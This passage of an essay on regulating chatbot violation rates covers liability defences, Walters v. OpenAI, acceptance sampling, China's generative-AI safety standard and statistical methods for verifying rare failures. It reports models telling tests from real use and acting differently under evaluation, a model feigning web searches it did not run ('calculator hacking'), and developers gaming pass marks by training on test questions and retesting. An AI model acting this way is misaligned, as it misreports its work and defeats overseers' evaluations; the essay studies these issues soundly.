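California's "reasonable measures" clauses make care part of the duty, so the state or the injured user has to prove that the operator's measures were inadequate, whereas a water plant, a debt collector or a telemarketer has to prove its excuse. This is a big advantage for operators, since they hold the test results and the logs. A legislature could choose a middle course between this and strict liability by excusing only operators that prove they took reasonable measures.

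Texas gives an operator 60 days to cure a violation, but the operator must document what it fixed and change its policies to prevent a repeat. This works well for a missing disclosure, which the operator can add, but less well for a violating reply the model produced by chance, because the operator can block that exact sentence but not everything similar.

A cure period also lets an operator launch an untested model, wait for a complaint and only then start testing. Texas partly offsets this by protecting defendants that discover a violation through their own testing.

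An operator that cites its low error rate as a defence should have evidence for it. *New Sheriff in Town?* (Darch, 2026) describes a Texas case against Pieces Technologies, which sold AI tools to hospitals and advertised extremely low hallucination rates. The attorney general alleged that the company lacked evidence for those rates. Pieces settled without paying a penalty or admitting liability, but for five years it must substantiate any performance figures it uses in marketing.

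### Walters v. OpenAI

A defamation case has tested how a court treats care and warnings when a chatbot produces a falsehood. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) recounts that, after several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a fictitious summary accusing the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in a Georgia state court, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

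The judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. She noted that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it could be inaccurate, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025).

The judge also found no negligence. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that she accepted expert testimony that OpenAI led the industry in trying to reduce such errors. Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it sometimes produced falsehoods. The judge answered that this would amount to strict liability. Under that standard, every error by any language model would prove negligence.

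Union Oil's storm basins were sure to overflow eventually, and that counted against the company. OpenAI's failures were also predictable, but this did not count against it. Union Oil faced strict liability and needed an excuse, while Walters had to prove that OpenAI was at fault.

Walters also admitted that he had suffered no damage, and Loeb & Loeb add that he couldn't recover punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, considers the claim so weak that the decision offers limited guidance. He adds that if general disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, such lawsuits are pointless. That would be a poor result, because a disclaimer takes almost no effort to add and protects careless operators as well as careful ones.

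Comparing OpenAI with its industry has a similar flaw, since the whole industry might be careless. According to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025), a New York University law clinic asked the judge to consider whether OpenAI could have used a different design that would have prevented the violation. This test is too easy to meet when replies are random, because almost any change to the software would have changed the random draw and probably avoided that particular sentence. A better test would be whether the other design would have lowered the violation rate at a reasonable cost.

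The ruling came from a trial court, so it doesn't bind other courts, and Tedone still saw unresolved questions in July 2026. A lawsuit against Google by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, might answer some of them. The company sued over an AI-generated statement that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River. The case moved to federal court, and Lambert, in *Defamation in the AI Age*, reports that the company asked in July 2025 to have it returned to state court. Unlike Walters, Wolf River claims actual damage, because it says the statement lost it business.

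### The same reply from two operators

Suppose two chatbots each tell a 15-year-old, "I'm a licensed doctor, and you don't need to see anyone else about this." The first operator tested its model, measured a violation rate of one in a million, runs filters for such claims and keeps full records. The second launched without tests or filters and doesn't know its rate. Both display a warning that the chatbot can make mistakes. In the table's scenario, the reply is unlawful and the safe harbour allows one violation in 100,000.

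| Rule | Tested model | Untested model |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty with no defence | Liable | Liable |
| Upset or emergency defence | Liable, because nothing exceptional happened | Liable |
| Good-faith error | Probably excused | Liable, because it had no procedures |
| Rate-based safe harbour | Excused | Liable, because it can't prove its rate |
| Reasonable measures | Probably no breach | Probably a breach |
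| 60-day cure period | Excused if it fixes the problem | Excused if it fixes the problem |
| Negligence, as in Walters | Probably not liable | Liable if the reply caused harm and the warning doesn't defeat the claim |

The warning protects much less here than it did against Walters's claim. Riehl was a journalist who could check the lawsuit himself, while a worried teenager may have no easy way to check the advice and may act on it immediately.

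The good-faith defence and the safe harbour lead to the same outcome for these two operators, but the outcomes can differ when careful work gives poor results. If the first operator's rate were one in 50,000, it would lose the safe harbour, although its procedures might still support a good-faith defence. An operator that launched an untested model with a rate of one in ten million would have neither defence, despite doing far less harm. That seems unfair to a lucky operator, but it gives every operator a reason to test before launch.

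The two defences also differ in how much work they make for courts. If a state sued over all 3,650 of the example service's yearly violations, the operator might have to show that its procedures suited each individual error. Under a rate-based safe harbour with a 30-day period, a court would have to examine about twelve rates for the year.

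## Sampling plans and China's pass marks for chatbots

A regulator applying a rate-based standard has to judge a chatbot's violation rate without reading every reply. Buyers of manufactured goods have a similar problem with shipments too big to check in full. They usually use acceptance sampling, in which they inspect some of the items and then accept or reject the whole shipment. China already tests chatbots in much the same way. Under a national standard in force since November 2025, a model passes if at least 90% of its replies to 1,000 or more risky questions are acceptable.

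### How a sampling plan works

An inspector draws *n* items at random from a batch, called a lot, and accepts the lot if at most *c* are defective. The sample size *n* and the acceptance number *c* make up the sampling plan.

Suppose a share *p* of a very large lot is defective. Any particular sequence of *d* defective and *n* − *d* good items has probability *p*ᵈ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵈ, and there are *n*!/(*d*!(*n* − *d*)!) such sequences. The chance that the lot passes is therefore

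Σ [*n*!/(*d*!(*n* − *d*)!)] × *p*ᵈ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵈ, summed over *d* from 0 to *c*.

The operating characteristic curve plots this chance against *p*. *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the handbook of the US standards institute NIST, calculates it for a plan that samples 52 items and passes the lot if at most three are defective. A lot with 1% defective items passes 99.8% of the time, one with 5% passes 74%, and one with 10% passes 22%.

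A sample's defect rate can differ from its lot's, so a sampling plan will sometimes reject a good lot or pass a bad one. Statisticians call the chance of rejecting a good lot the producer's risk and the chance of passing a bad one the consumer's risk. Calculating these risks requires deciding which defect rates count as good and bad. If 2% is good and 12% is bad, the NIST plan has a producer's risk of 2% and a consumer's risk of 11.5%. A designer can also choose the two rates and the two risks first, then have a computer search for *n* and *c*.

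For a chatbot, the lot might be all the replies one version of the model gives in a month. The operator then bears the producer's risk, and the public bears the consumer's risk.

### Plans that allow no failures

A plan with *c* = 0 rejects the lot after a single defect. The chance of passing the lot is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *How do I create an accept on none (C=0) acceptance sampling plan?*, a help page from the statistics software company Minitab, gives zero-defect programmes as the typical use. The table compares the NIST plan with two zero-failure plans, one with the same sample size and one with about the same chance of passing a lot that is 12% defective.

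| True share defective | 52 items, up to 3 defects | 52 items, no defects | 17 items, no defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% pass | 59% | 84% |
| 2% | 98% | 35% | 71% |
| 5% | 74% | 7% | 42% |
| 10% | 22% | 0.4% | 17% |
| 12% | 11.5% | 0.1% | 11% |

The 17-item plan gives the buyer about the same protection against very bad lots with a third of the inspection. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, recommends zero-failure plans to reduce inspection, but only when the supplier is extremely confident in its quality. The disadvantage for the supplier is that the 17-item plan rejects 16% of lots that are only 1% defective, compared with 0.2% under the plan that allows three defects.

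A lot can contain defective items even if the sample has none. The 17-item plan passes most lots in which one item in 50 is defective. A longer test has the same limitation at a lower failure rate. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 replies has a 37% chance of giving 1,000 replies without a failure. Setting *c* to zero therefore works like a limit on the failure rate that depends on the sample size, so it can't give lawmakers zero tolerance.

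### The inspection standards

The main international reference is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), or ISO 2859-1. Its tables are organised by the acceptance quality limit (AQL), roughly the worst average failure rate the buyer considers satisfactory. The best-known American version was the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), or MIL-STD-105E. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-105E (Notice 1)* (1995) cancelled it and referred buyers to a civilian standard, ANSI/ASQ Z1.4. According to Quality Digest, a lot whose failure rate equals the AQL has roughly a 95% chance of passing under Z1.4 plans.

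The military standard separated the inspection rule from the supplier's legal duty, so choosing an AQL did not give the contractor "the right to supply any defective unit of product". EPA treats its permit limits similarly. A chatbot law could likewise tolerate some failures in a test and still hold the operator liable for each unlawful reply that reaches a user.

Both standards are mainly for a continuing series of lots, and inspection gets stricter or looser as results come in. Under MIL-STD-105E, inspectors switched to a tightened plan after rejecting two of five or fewer consecutive lots, and returned to the normal plan after accepting five in a row. If they rejected five lots under the tightened plan, they stopped accepting the product until the supplier had fixed the cause. The 2026 edition of the ISO standard adds a way for inspectors to skip some lots from suppliers with a consistently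 good record.

These switching rules would suit an operator that reports every month, except that a good record with an old model shouldn't qualify a new one for lighter inspection. ISO intends its procedures for lots from one producer using one production process, and a new model is in effect a new process.

MIL-STD-105E covered AQLs down to 0.01%, or one failure in 10,000, and stated that it did not suit quality measured in parts per million. The example service's failure rate is a hundred times lower than 0.01%, and checking such a low rate takes much larger samples.

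### The legal status of China's standard

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025) is the Chinese text of the standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The details here come from *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The standard's drafters included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek, universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

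The "T" marks a recommended standard, the term the China Communications Standards Association (2025) uses for another standard with the same prefix. Operators still have a strong reason to follow it. China's binding 2023 regulations on generative AI require public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the government, and the new standard's introduction lists support for filing among its purposes. Under its predecessor from the same standards committee, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), companies were to assess themselves against the requirements when they filed, or hire an outside agency to do so, and submit the report.

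The 90% mark is in the document's main text, as something providers "shall" ensure, but the tolerances for mistaken refusals appear only in an appendix of reference methods. The main text also tells providers to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others, which, read literally, allows no errors. CSET doubts how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fast Chinese companies compete and release new models.

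The pass marks help determine whether a service is fit to launch. The standard sets no penalty for a bad reply after launch, so it doesn't create per-output liability. It also contains no safe harbour that would excuse the 10% failure rate a passing model may have.

### What the tests require

An acceptable reply contains none of 31 listed risks, which fall into five groups:

- eight under "socialist core values", including subverting state power, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods
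- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or revealing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, including harm to health, defamation and breaches of privacy
- two for sensitive services such as medicine and counselling, covering grossly inaccurate and unhelpful replies

The developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions in every language and medium the service offers. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk and 20 on each of the others, and the developer must update it at least monthly. Human graders check the replies to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random. Software also checks a sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90% of the replies must pass in each check.

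Two more banks, with at least 500 questions each, test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more. The other contains questions it should answer, including ones about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of the same size. A chatbot that declined every question would get perfect scores on the first two tests and fail the third. Most American chatbot laws have no such check on over-refusal.

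### The curves for the Chinese tests

With the smallest permitted samples, the main test has *n* = 1,000 and *c* = 100, and each refusal test has *n* = 300 and *c* = 15. The binomial formula gives these chances of passing.

| True failure rate | Main test, 1,000 questions | Each refusal test, 300 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Over 99.9% | 98% |
| 4% | Over 99.9% | 85% |
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 57% |
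| 6% | Over 99.9% | 28% |
| 7% | Over 99.9% | 10% |
| 8% | 99% | 3% |
| 9% | 88% | Under 1% |
| 10% | 53% | Under 1% |
| 11% | 17% | Under 1% |
| 12% | 3% | Under 1% |

The main test reliably separates models with an 8% failure rate from those with a 12% rate. A model exactly at the mark has only slightly better than even odds of passing, so a sensible developer aims for a lower failure rate, as the water polluters did. To have a 95% chance of passing a given test, a model needs a true failure rate of about 8.5% for the main test and 3.3% for a refusal test. The refusal tests are less precise because their samples are smaller. A model must pass both of them, and with a true failure rate of 4% on each and independent results, it would do so about 72% of the time.

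The standard sets only a minimum sample size, so the developer can choose a larger one. A larger sample raises the chance of passing for a model slightly better than the mark and lowers it for one slightly worse. With 20,000 questions, a model at 9.5% would pass about 99% of the time and a model at 10.5% about 1% of the time. A developer that suspects its model is at 11% therefore has a better chance with the minimum of 1,000 questions, which would give that model a 17% chance of passing.

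The table treats the questions as a random draw from a huge pool. A sample of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 covers half the bank, so it estimates the bank's failure rate more precisely than these figures suggest. But the bank is a small selection of what users might ask, and the developer chooses it.

### Why a 10% mark is less lenient than it looks

A 10% failure rate would be terrible in ordinary use, because the example service would send a million bad replies a day. But the test covers only questions about the listed risks, and the standard describes a safety test bank as a collection of questions that can make the target model produce risky output. The pass rate also applies to the model's output before any filtering.

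Suppose one prompt in 1,000 on the example service is as risky as the questions in the bank. If the model fails 10% of those and none of the rest, its violation rate is one in 10,000 before filtering. Filters that catch 99% of the failures reduce this to one in a million, the example service's rate. A service using a model that barely passes the Chinese test could therefore reach 99.9999% compliance.

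Converting the pass mark into a limit on *p* requires knowing the share of risky prompts. That share differs between services, and the standard doesn't require anyone to measure it. A regulator that wants to limit harm to users needs to know it as well as the test result.

If the definition of the bank requires questions that can make the particular model being tested fail, a better model needs harder questions. Two developers can both report 92% with banks of very different difficulty, so the percentages are a poor basis for comparing the developers.

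### Training on the test questions

The standard suggests using the safety test bank to improve the model and then testing it again. This is good engineering because the bank shows developers what to fix, but it makes the bank unreliable as a test. The model may learn the right replies to those questions without learning how to handle similar ones.

Suppose a model fails 15% of fresh questions but only 2% of those it has trained on. If all 1,000 test questions are fresh, its chance of passing is below one in 100,000. If half are familiar, its average failure rate is 8.5%, and it passes about 96% of the time. The standard requires monthly updates to the question bank but doesn't specify how many questions must be new.

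telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* relays a Wall Street Journal report on agencies that coach companies' chatbots to pass the test. Some of this coaching presumably makes the chatbots comply better in real use too. A regulator could find out how much by keeping a private bank of test questions and comparing each model's score on it with the score the developer reports.

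### One total for 31 risks

The main test adds up all failures, so an unhelpful reply from a medical chatbot counts as much as one that endangers someone's life. A question bank can also meet the rules with very few questions on a serious subject. Encouraging self-harm probably belongs under harm to health, which needs only 20 questions out of 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them, and a model that failed all ten would use up a tenth of the failures it is allowed.

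A model could fail every question on all seven risks to other people's rights, including health, defamation and privacy, and still pass practically every time if it answered the rest correctly. With 20 questions on each, these risks make up 7% of a 2,000-question bank, or about 70 questions in the sample. The refusal tests might not reveal these failures either, because the bank of questions to refuse only has to cover the political and discrimination risks.

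Industrial inspectors deal with this by grading defects. MIL-STD-105E distinguished critical defects, which are likely to make a product unsafe, from major and minor ones, and allowed a separate AQL for each group. A product could therefore pass with scratched paint but would fail with bad brakes.

A chatbot regulator could do the same by testing 300 questions about self-harm and allowing no failures. A model that failed 1% of such questions would pass about 5% of the time, and one that failed one in 1,000 would pass 74% of the time. A model that failed 6.6%, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on OpenAI's own hard prompts about self-harm, would almost never pass. OpenAI's prompts may well be harder than a Chinese developer's, so a regulator would have to choose the questions before setting the pass mark. It would also have to reserve such strict plans for a few grave subjects, because if it required 50 replies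 without a failure on each of the 31 risks, a model that failed one question in 1,000 would be rejected about 79% of the time.

### Filing in practice and repeated attempts

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that 1,245 services had completed filing by the end of October 2026. Of these, 133 were filed in September and October, including one designed for human-like interaction. Another 955 applications had completed a simpler registration with local offices because they call a model that is already filed. If those offices rely on the filed model's results, they can miss the effect of an operator's own instructions, which Qi and colleagues found can sharply raise the rate of false replies.

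*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, gives the most detailed account of the process, based on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. Companies submitted their internal tests and gave officials accounts to try the model before launch. Officials could then ask for several rounds of further training until they were satisfied. Some lawyers said that outside agencies ran the official tests. The contents of those tests were secret, but the interviewees agreed that content control was the top priority. *Communist AI?* (Davies, 2024) cites a Financial Times report that officials were testing models on politically sensitive topics and questions about Xi Jinping.

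The question banks that companies prepared seem to have been much larger than the current minimum. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report that the regulator wanted 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model should refuse, about half of them political. These accounts all predate the 2025 standard, and Bit Wise's sources described procedures that kept changing, so practice may differ now.

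One of the lawyers told Bit Wise that it wasn't really possible to fail. If a company's model did badly, the company adjusted it and tried again. The government published only the successes, so the 1,245 filings can't show how selective the process is.

Retesting is harmless if the model has really improved, but otherwise it gives the model more chances to pass by luck. A model with a true failure rate of 12% passes the main test about 3% of the time, but it has a 24% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts with fresh samples. At a failure rate of 11%, the chance is 60% in just five attempts. A developer that runs the test in private can repeat it as often as it likes and report only the best result.

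The regulator could remedy this by adapting the switching rules and lowering the number of permitted failures from 100 to 80 in 1,000 after a failed attempt. A model whose failure rate was still 10% would then pass about 2% of the time, while one that had improved to 7% would pass about 90% of the time. This works only if the developer has to report every attempt.

Outsiders can check very little of this. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers. Only 31 had a published safety result that matched the specific model, and nine had one by launch. The companies may have tested the others privately, as they would have to when filing a model for a public service. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*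 (Chen, 2026) reports that the state is also building its own safety benchmark, which covers concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. If the state kept the questions secret and gave every model the same ones, developers could no longer train on them or choose easy ones.

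## What it takes to verify a low violation rate

A test of 1,000 questions is far too small to confirm a violation rate of one in a million. A regulator has to grade millions of replies to do that, and the grader's mistakes can easily outnumber the violations.

### The rule of three

Suppose a regulator draws *n* replies at random from a service's traffic, grades them all correctly and finds no violations. If the true rate is *p*, a clean sample has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The regulator can rule out any rate that would make a clean sample less than 5% likely, so the highest remaining rate satisfies

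(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* clean replies, the regulator can be 95% confident that the rate is at most 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, apply the same arithmetic to a sample of 100,000 conversations, which has a 95% chance of containing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs 0.003% of the time. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) uses it to calculate how many samples are needed to detect a model copying a passage from its training data.

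Showing a rate of one in a million therefore takes 3 million clean replies. The example service sends that many in about seven hours, but grading them by hand at 30 seconds each would take 25,000 hours and cost $500,000 at $20 an hour. A service with a true rate of exactly one in a million would probably fail the test, because the sample would contain three violations on average and be clean only 5% of the time. A service with a true rate of one in ten million would pass 74% of the time.

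A sample that contains violations can still bound the rate, but the bound is higher. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 with one violation and 6.3 with two. To measure the rate to within 20%, rather than just bound it, a regulator needs a sample with about 96 violations, which for the example service means about 96 million replies.

The clean-year rate of 1.4 in 100 billion is far too low to verify in practice. Showing it would take about 213 billion clean replies, or 58 years of the example service's traffic. The number of years is the same for a service of any size, because any service with a 95% chance of a clean year expects 0.051 violations a year, and 3 divided by 0.051 is about 58.

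The rule of three also assumes that the grader knows what to look for. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used an automated audit to look for new kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. They assumed that the audit would reliably detect a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample. With about 700,000 conversations, and allowing for up to ten new kinds, the lowest rate they could be confident of detecting was 0.00286%, nearly seven times the rate given by the rule of three.

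### The same limit for aircraft and cars

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) examined the same problem for flight software that may fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is 34 years of continuous testing on 10,000 computers. They also rejected the shortcut of having several separately written programs vote, because it works only if the programs fail independently, and confirming that would itself take an impractical amount of testing.

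*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how much driving it would take to verify the death rate of self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

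Chatbots accumulate experience much faster than cars, but their violations can be harder to count. Someone has to judge whether a chatbot flattered a child too much, whereas everyone can agree on whether a crash killed someone.

### When the grader errs more often than the model

Suppose software grades the 3 million replies and wrongly flags one lawful reply in 1,000. It would raise 3,000 false alarms, while the replies contain three real violations. A regulator who counted every flag as a violation would put the violation rate at one in 1,000, a thousand times too high.

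Epidemiologists have a standard correction for this, which Rogan and Gladen published in *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test* (1978). Let *h* be the share of violations that the grader catches and *a* the share of lawful replies that it wrongly flags. The share of all replies that it flags is then

*r* = *hp* + *a*(1 − *p*),

and solving for the violation rate gives

*p* = (*r* − *a*)/(*h* − *a*).

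The correction works well when violations are common. Suppose a grader catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of lawful replies. If it flags 7% of the replies in a hard test, the corrected violation rate is 6.7%.

The formula becomes unreliable when *p* is much smaller than *a*, because the result is then a tiny difference between two nearly equal numbers. The count of false alarms varies by about 55 from one sample of 3 million to the next, far more than the three real violations, so the formula gives a negative rate about half the time. With a hit rate of 90%, reducing this noise to a fifth of the true rate would take about 31 billion graded replies, more than eight years of the example service's traffic.

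Even that assumes the regulator knows *a* exactly. If the false-alarm rate is 0.11% and the regulator believes it is 0.10%, the corrected count will be about 330 violations when there are three. The regulator has to estimate *a* from replies that people have already checked, and the rate may be different on other replies.

One false alarm in 1,000 is pessimistic for some subjects. A grader's false-alarm rate can't exceed the share of replies it flags, rightly or wrongly, and Williams and colleagues report extremism in only about one in a million replies in GPT-5's traffic. Their grader's false-alarm rate for extremism was therefore probably below one in 100,000. At that rate, 3 million replies could still produce up to 30 false alarms.

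### Reviewing twice and sampling unevenly

The usual remedy for false alarms is to have people check only the flagged replies. At two minutes each, 3,000 flags take 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours for reading everything. If a reviewer wrongly confirms one false alarm in 100, about 30 remain, still ten times the number of real violations. A second, independent reviewer would bring that number below one. But the two may make the same mistakes where the rule is vague, and careful people can disagree about what counts as excessive praise.

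A second stage does not find violations that the software misses, because no person sees them. Checking 3,000 unflagged replies and finding them all lawful shows only that the violation rate among unflagged replies is below one in 1,000. A better method is to plant known violations among the replies. If the software catches 270 of 300, its hit rate is about 90%, and the regulator can divide the number of confirmed violations by 0.9 to estimate the total. This assumes that planted violations are as easy to catch as real ones, which is doubtful because testers can only plant kinds that somebody has already recognised.

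Stratified sampling reduces the number of replies that need checking by sampling more heavily where violations are likely. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 on the example service concerns a risky subject, and these prompts lead to nine of the ten daily violations. Ten days of risky traffic would contain 100,000 replies with about 90 violations, enough to measure that part of the rate to within about 20%. Finding 90 violations by sampling all traffic evenly would take 90 million replies. The regulator then weights each group's violation rate by its share of traffic to estimate the overall rate.

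The rule of three still applies to the other 99.9% of traffic. Showing that its violation rate is below one in a million takes 3 million replies without a violation, however well the regulator has measured the risky part. Stratified sampling therefore gives a more precise estimate of anticipated risks but helps much less with unanticipated ones.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Importance sampling applies the same idea to the model's random choices. Testers alter the model so that it breaks the rule often, draw replies from the altered version and give each violation a reduced weight. If *P*(*x*) is the original model's probability of writing reply *x* and *Q*(*x*) is the altered model's, the estimate from *k* draws is

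(1/*k*) × Σ [*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)], summed over the draws that break the rule.

For example, suppose the altered model writes a particular unlawful reply once in ten draws and the original writes it once in 100,000. Each appearance then counts as one ten-thousandth of a violation. A hundred draws from the altered model contain about ten such replies, which add up to one thousandth of a violation, so the estimated rate is one in 100,000. A hundred draws from the original model would almost certainly have contained none.

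Angell and colleagues made their altered models by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it writes. They could estimate probabilities around one in 10,000 from 500 draws, and overall they matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer draws. They checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary draws per prompt, which is too few to confirm the much smaller probabilities that the method also produces. The method requires the model's weights, which an outside regulator would have to obtain from the developer. It also requires an altered model that fails in the same ways as the original. If the altered model seldom writes the original's most common violation, a small sample will usually miss it and the estimate will be too low.

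Each of these estimates is for a single prompt. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also fixes the prompt, to isolate the problem of finding rare replies, and notes that the risk in deployment may depend on an average over many prompts. To estimate that average, a regulator would have to repeat the process for a representative sample of prompts.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies the opposite case, in which the model is deterministic and the prompts vary. Wu and Hilton used three very small models, random strings of tokens as prompts, and single next tokens as the rare outputs. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts to find the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. They then tested methods for estimating those probabilities, limiting each method to 65,536 runs.

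Two of the methods used importance sampling to search for prompts that made the target token likely. The other two extrapolated from the model's internal activity. The better of these two extrapolation methods took the model's state just before it chose a token, split that state into two parts, and combined the first part from each run with the second part from each of the other runs. This turned 65,536 real runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones, assuming that the two parts vary independently.

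Importance sampling did best, and the simpler extrapolation barely beat a constant guess. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* attributes errors in the splitting method to its independence assumption, which mostly leads it to overestimate the probability of rare events. Overestimates are safer for the public, but they could cause a compliant operator to fail. Wu and Hilton also adjusted the raw estimates using known probabilities for other tokens, which a regulator would not have.

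### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues use a small test to forecast how risky the worst prompts in a large deployment will be. They estimate each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a violation, and look at how the highest values grow with the number of prompts. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it does so with every further tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 has a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. In practice, they fit a straight line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities, plotted on a suitable scale, and extend it.

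For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, the forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts of the chance of at least one violation, which matters most under zero tolerance, were off by a factor of about 20 on average when they were based on 1,000 prompts. The forecasts never extrapolated by more than about a thousandfold, whereas a year of the example service's traffic is 3.65 million times as large as a test of 1,000 prompts. The test and deployment prompts also came from the same source.

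Angell and colleagues reported reliable forecasts with the same general approach, but their test was easy. They split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so nearly every request in the larger "deployment" part also had rewordings in the test part.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that these forecasts assume that the line stays straight far beyond the data and that the test includes the kinds of prompts that cause the worst failures. They tried the method on real prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

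One proposal is to train the model so that its riskiest prompts follow the line. In two artificial settings, this training reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 without making the worst failures more likely. It could be useful to a regulator, but an operator that trains its model to fit a forecasting formula should have to test the forecast on kinds of prompts left out of the training.

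Extrapolation has one clear advantage over importance sampling, which is that testers don't have to deliberately produce many severe failures. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that doing so can be dangerous even in a test. For example, testers should not have to generate working weapon instructions to estimate how rarely a chatbot gives them.

### New models and unrealistic tests

Each of these measurements applies to one version of a model, so the count of clean replies restarts when the operator replaces that version. Williams and colleagues measured hateful content in the traffic of four successive OpenAI models between August 2025 and March 2026 and found rates of 11.4, 38.0, 17.8 and 39.0 per 100,000 replies. An operator that kept quoting the third model's rate after switching to the fourth would have understated the new rate by more than half.

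Old measurements still have some value. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each of 20 rates would stay the same as under GPT-5.2 was about as accurate overall as OpenAI's simulation, in which the new model rewrites replies in old conversations. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but an operator can't know in advance which rates will change that much.

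The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. Engineers can probably reduce these differences.

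Hard test prompts are a worse guide than simulation. Among policy categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, OpenAI's hard prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, close to chance, compared with 92% for the simulation. Models can also easily recognise conventional tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every kind of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. This may affect test results, since Qi and colleagues found that telling models about an evaluation tended to lower the rates of false records and risky actions, though only weakly.

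### Access to private conversations

The best evidence about a chatbot's violation rate is therefore its users' conversations, which may include details of their illnesses, marriages and worst moments. For the simulations, OpenAI automatically removed identifying information from about 1.3 million conversations, all from users who permit such use. Someone who has described their job, town and diagnosis may still be identifiable after their name is removed. Two-stage review helps protect privacy as well as reduce cost, because people read only 3,000 conversations and software reads the rest.

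Asking for consent makes the sample less representative. OpenAI also left out temporary chats, business customers and conversations with attached files. People may well choose temporary chats for the subjects that chatbot laws regulate. If the excluded conversations made up 20% of traffic and had five times the violation rate of the rest, the overall rate would be 1.8 times the measured one.

Outsiders usually can't see any of this data. Sheahan and Carroll tested WildChat as a public substitute. It contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real traffic. For 95% of the predictions, the predicted rate was within a factor of 11 of the real one. An outsider could use such a test to find a service whose violation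 rate is a hundred times the claimed rate, but not to tell whether an operator is just above or just below a limit.

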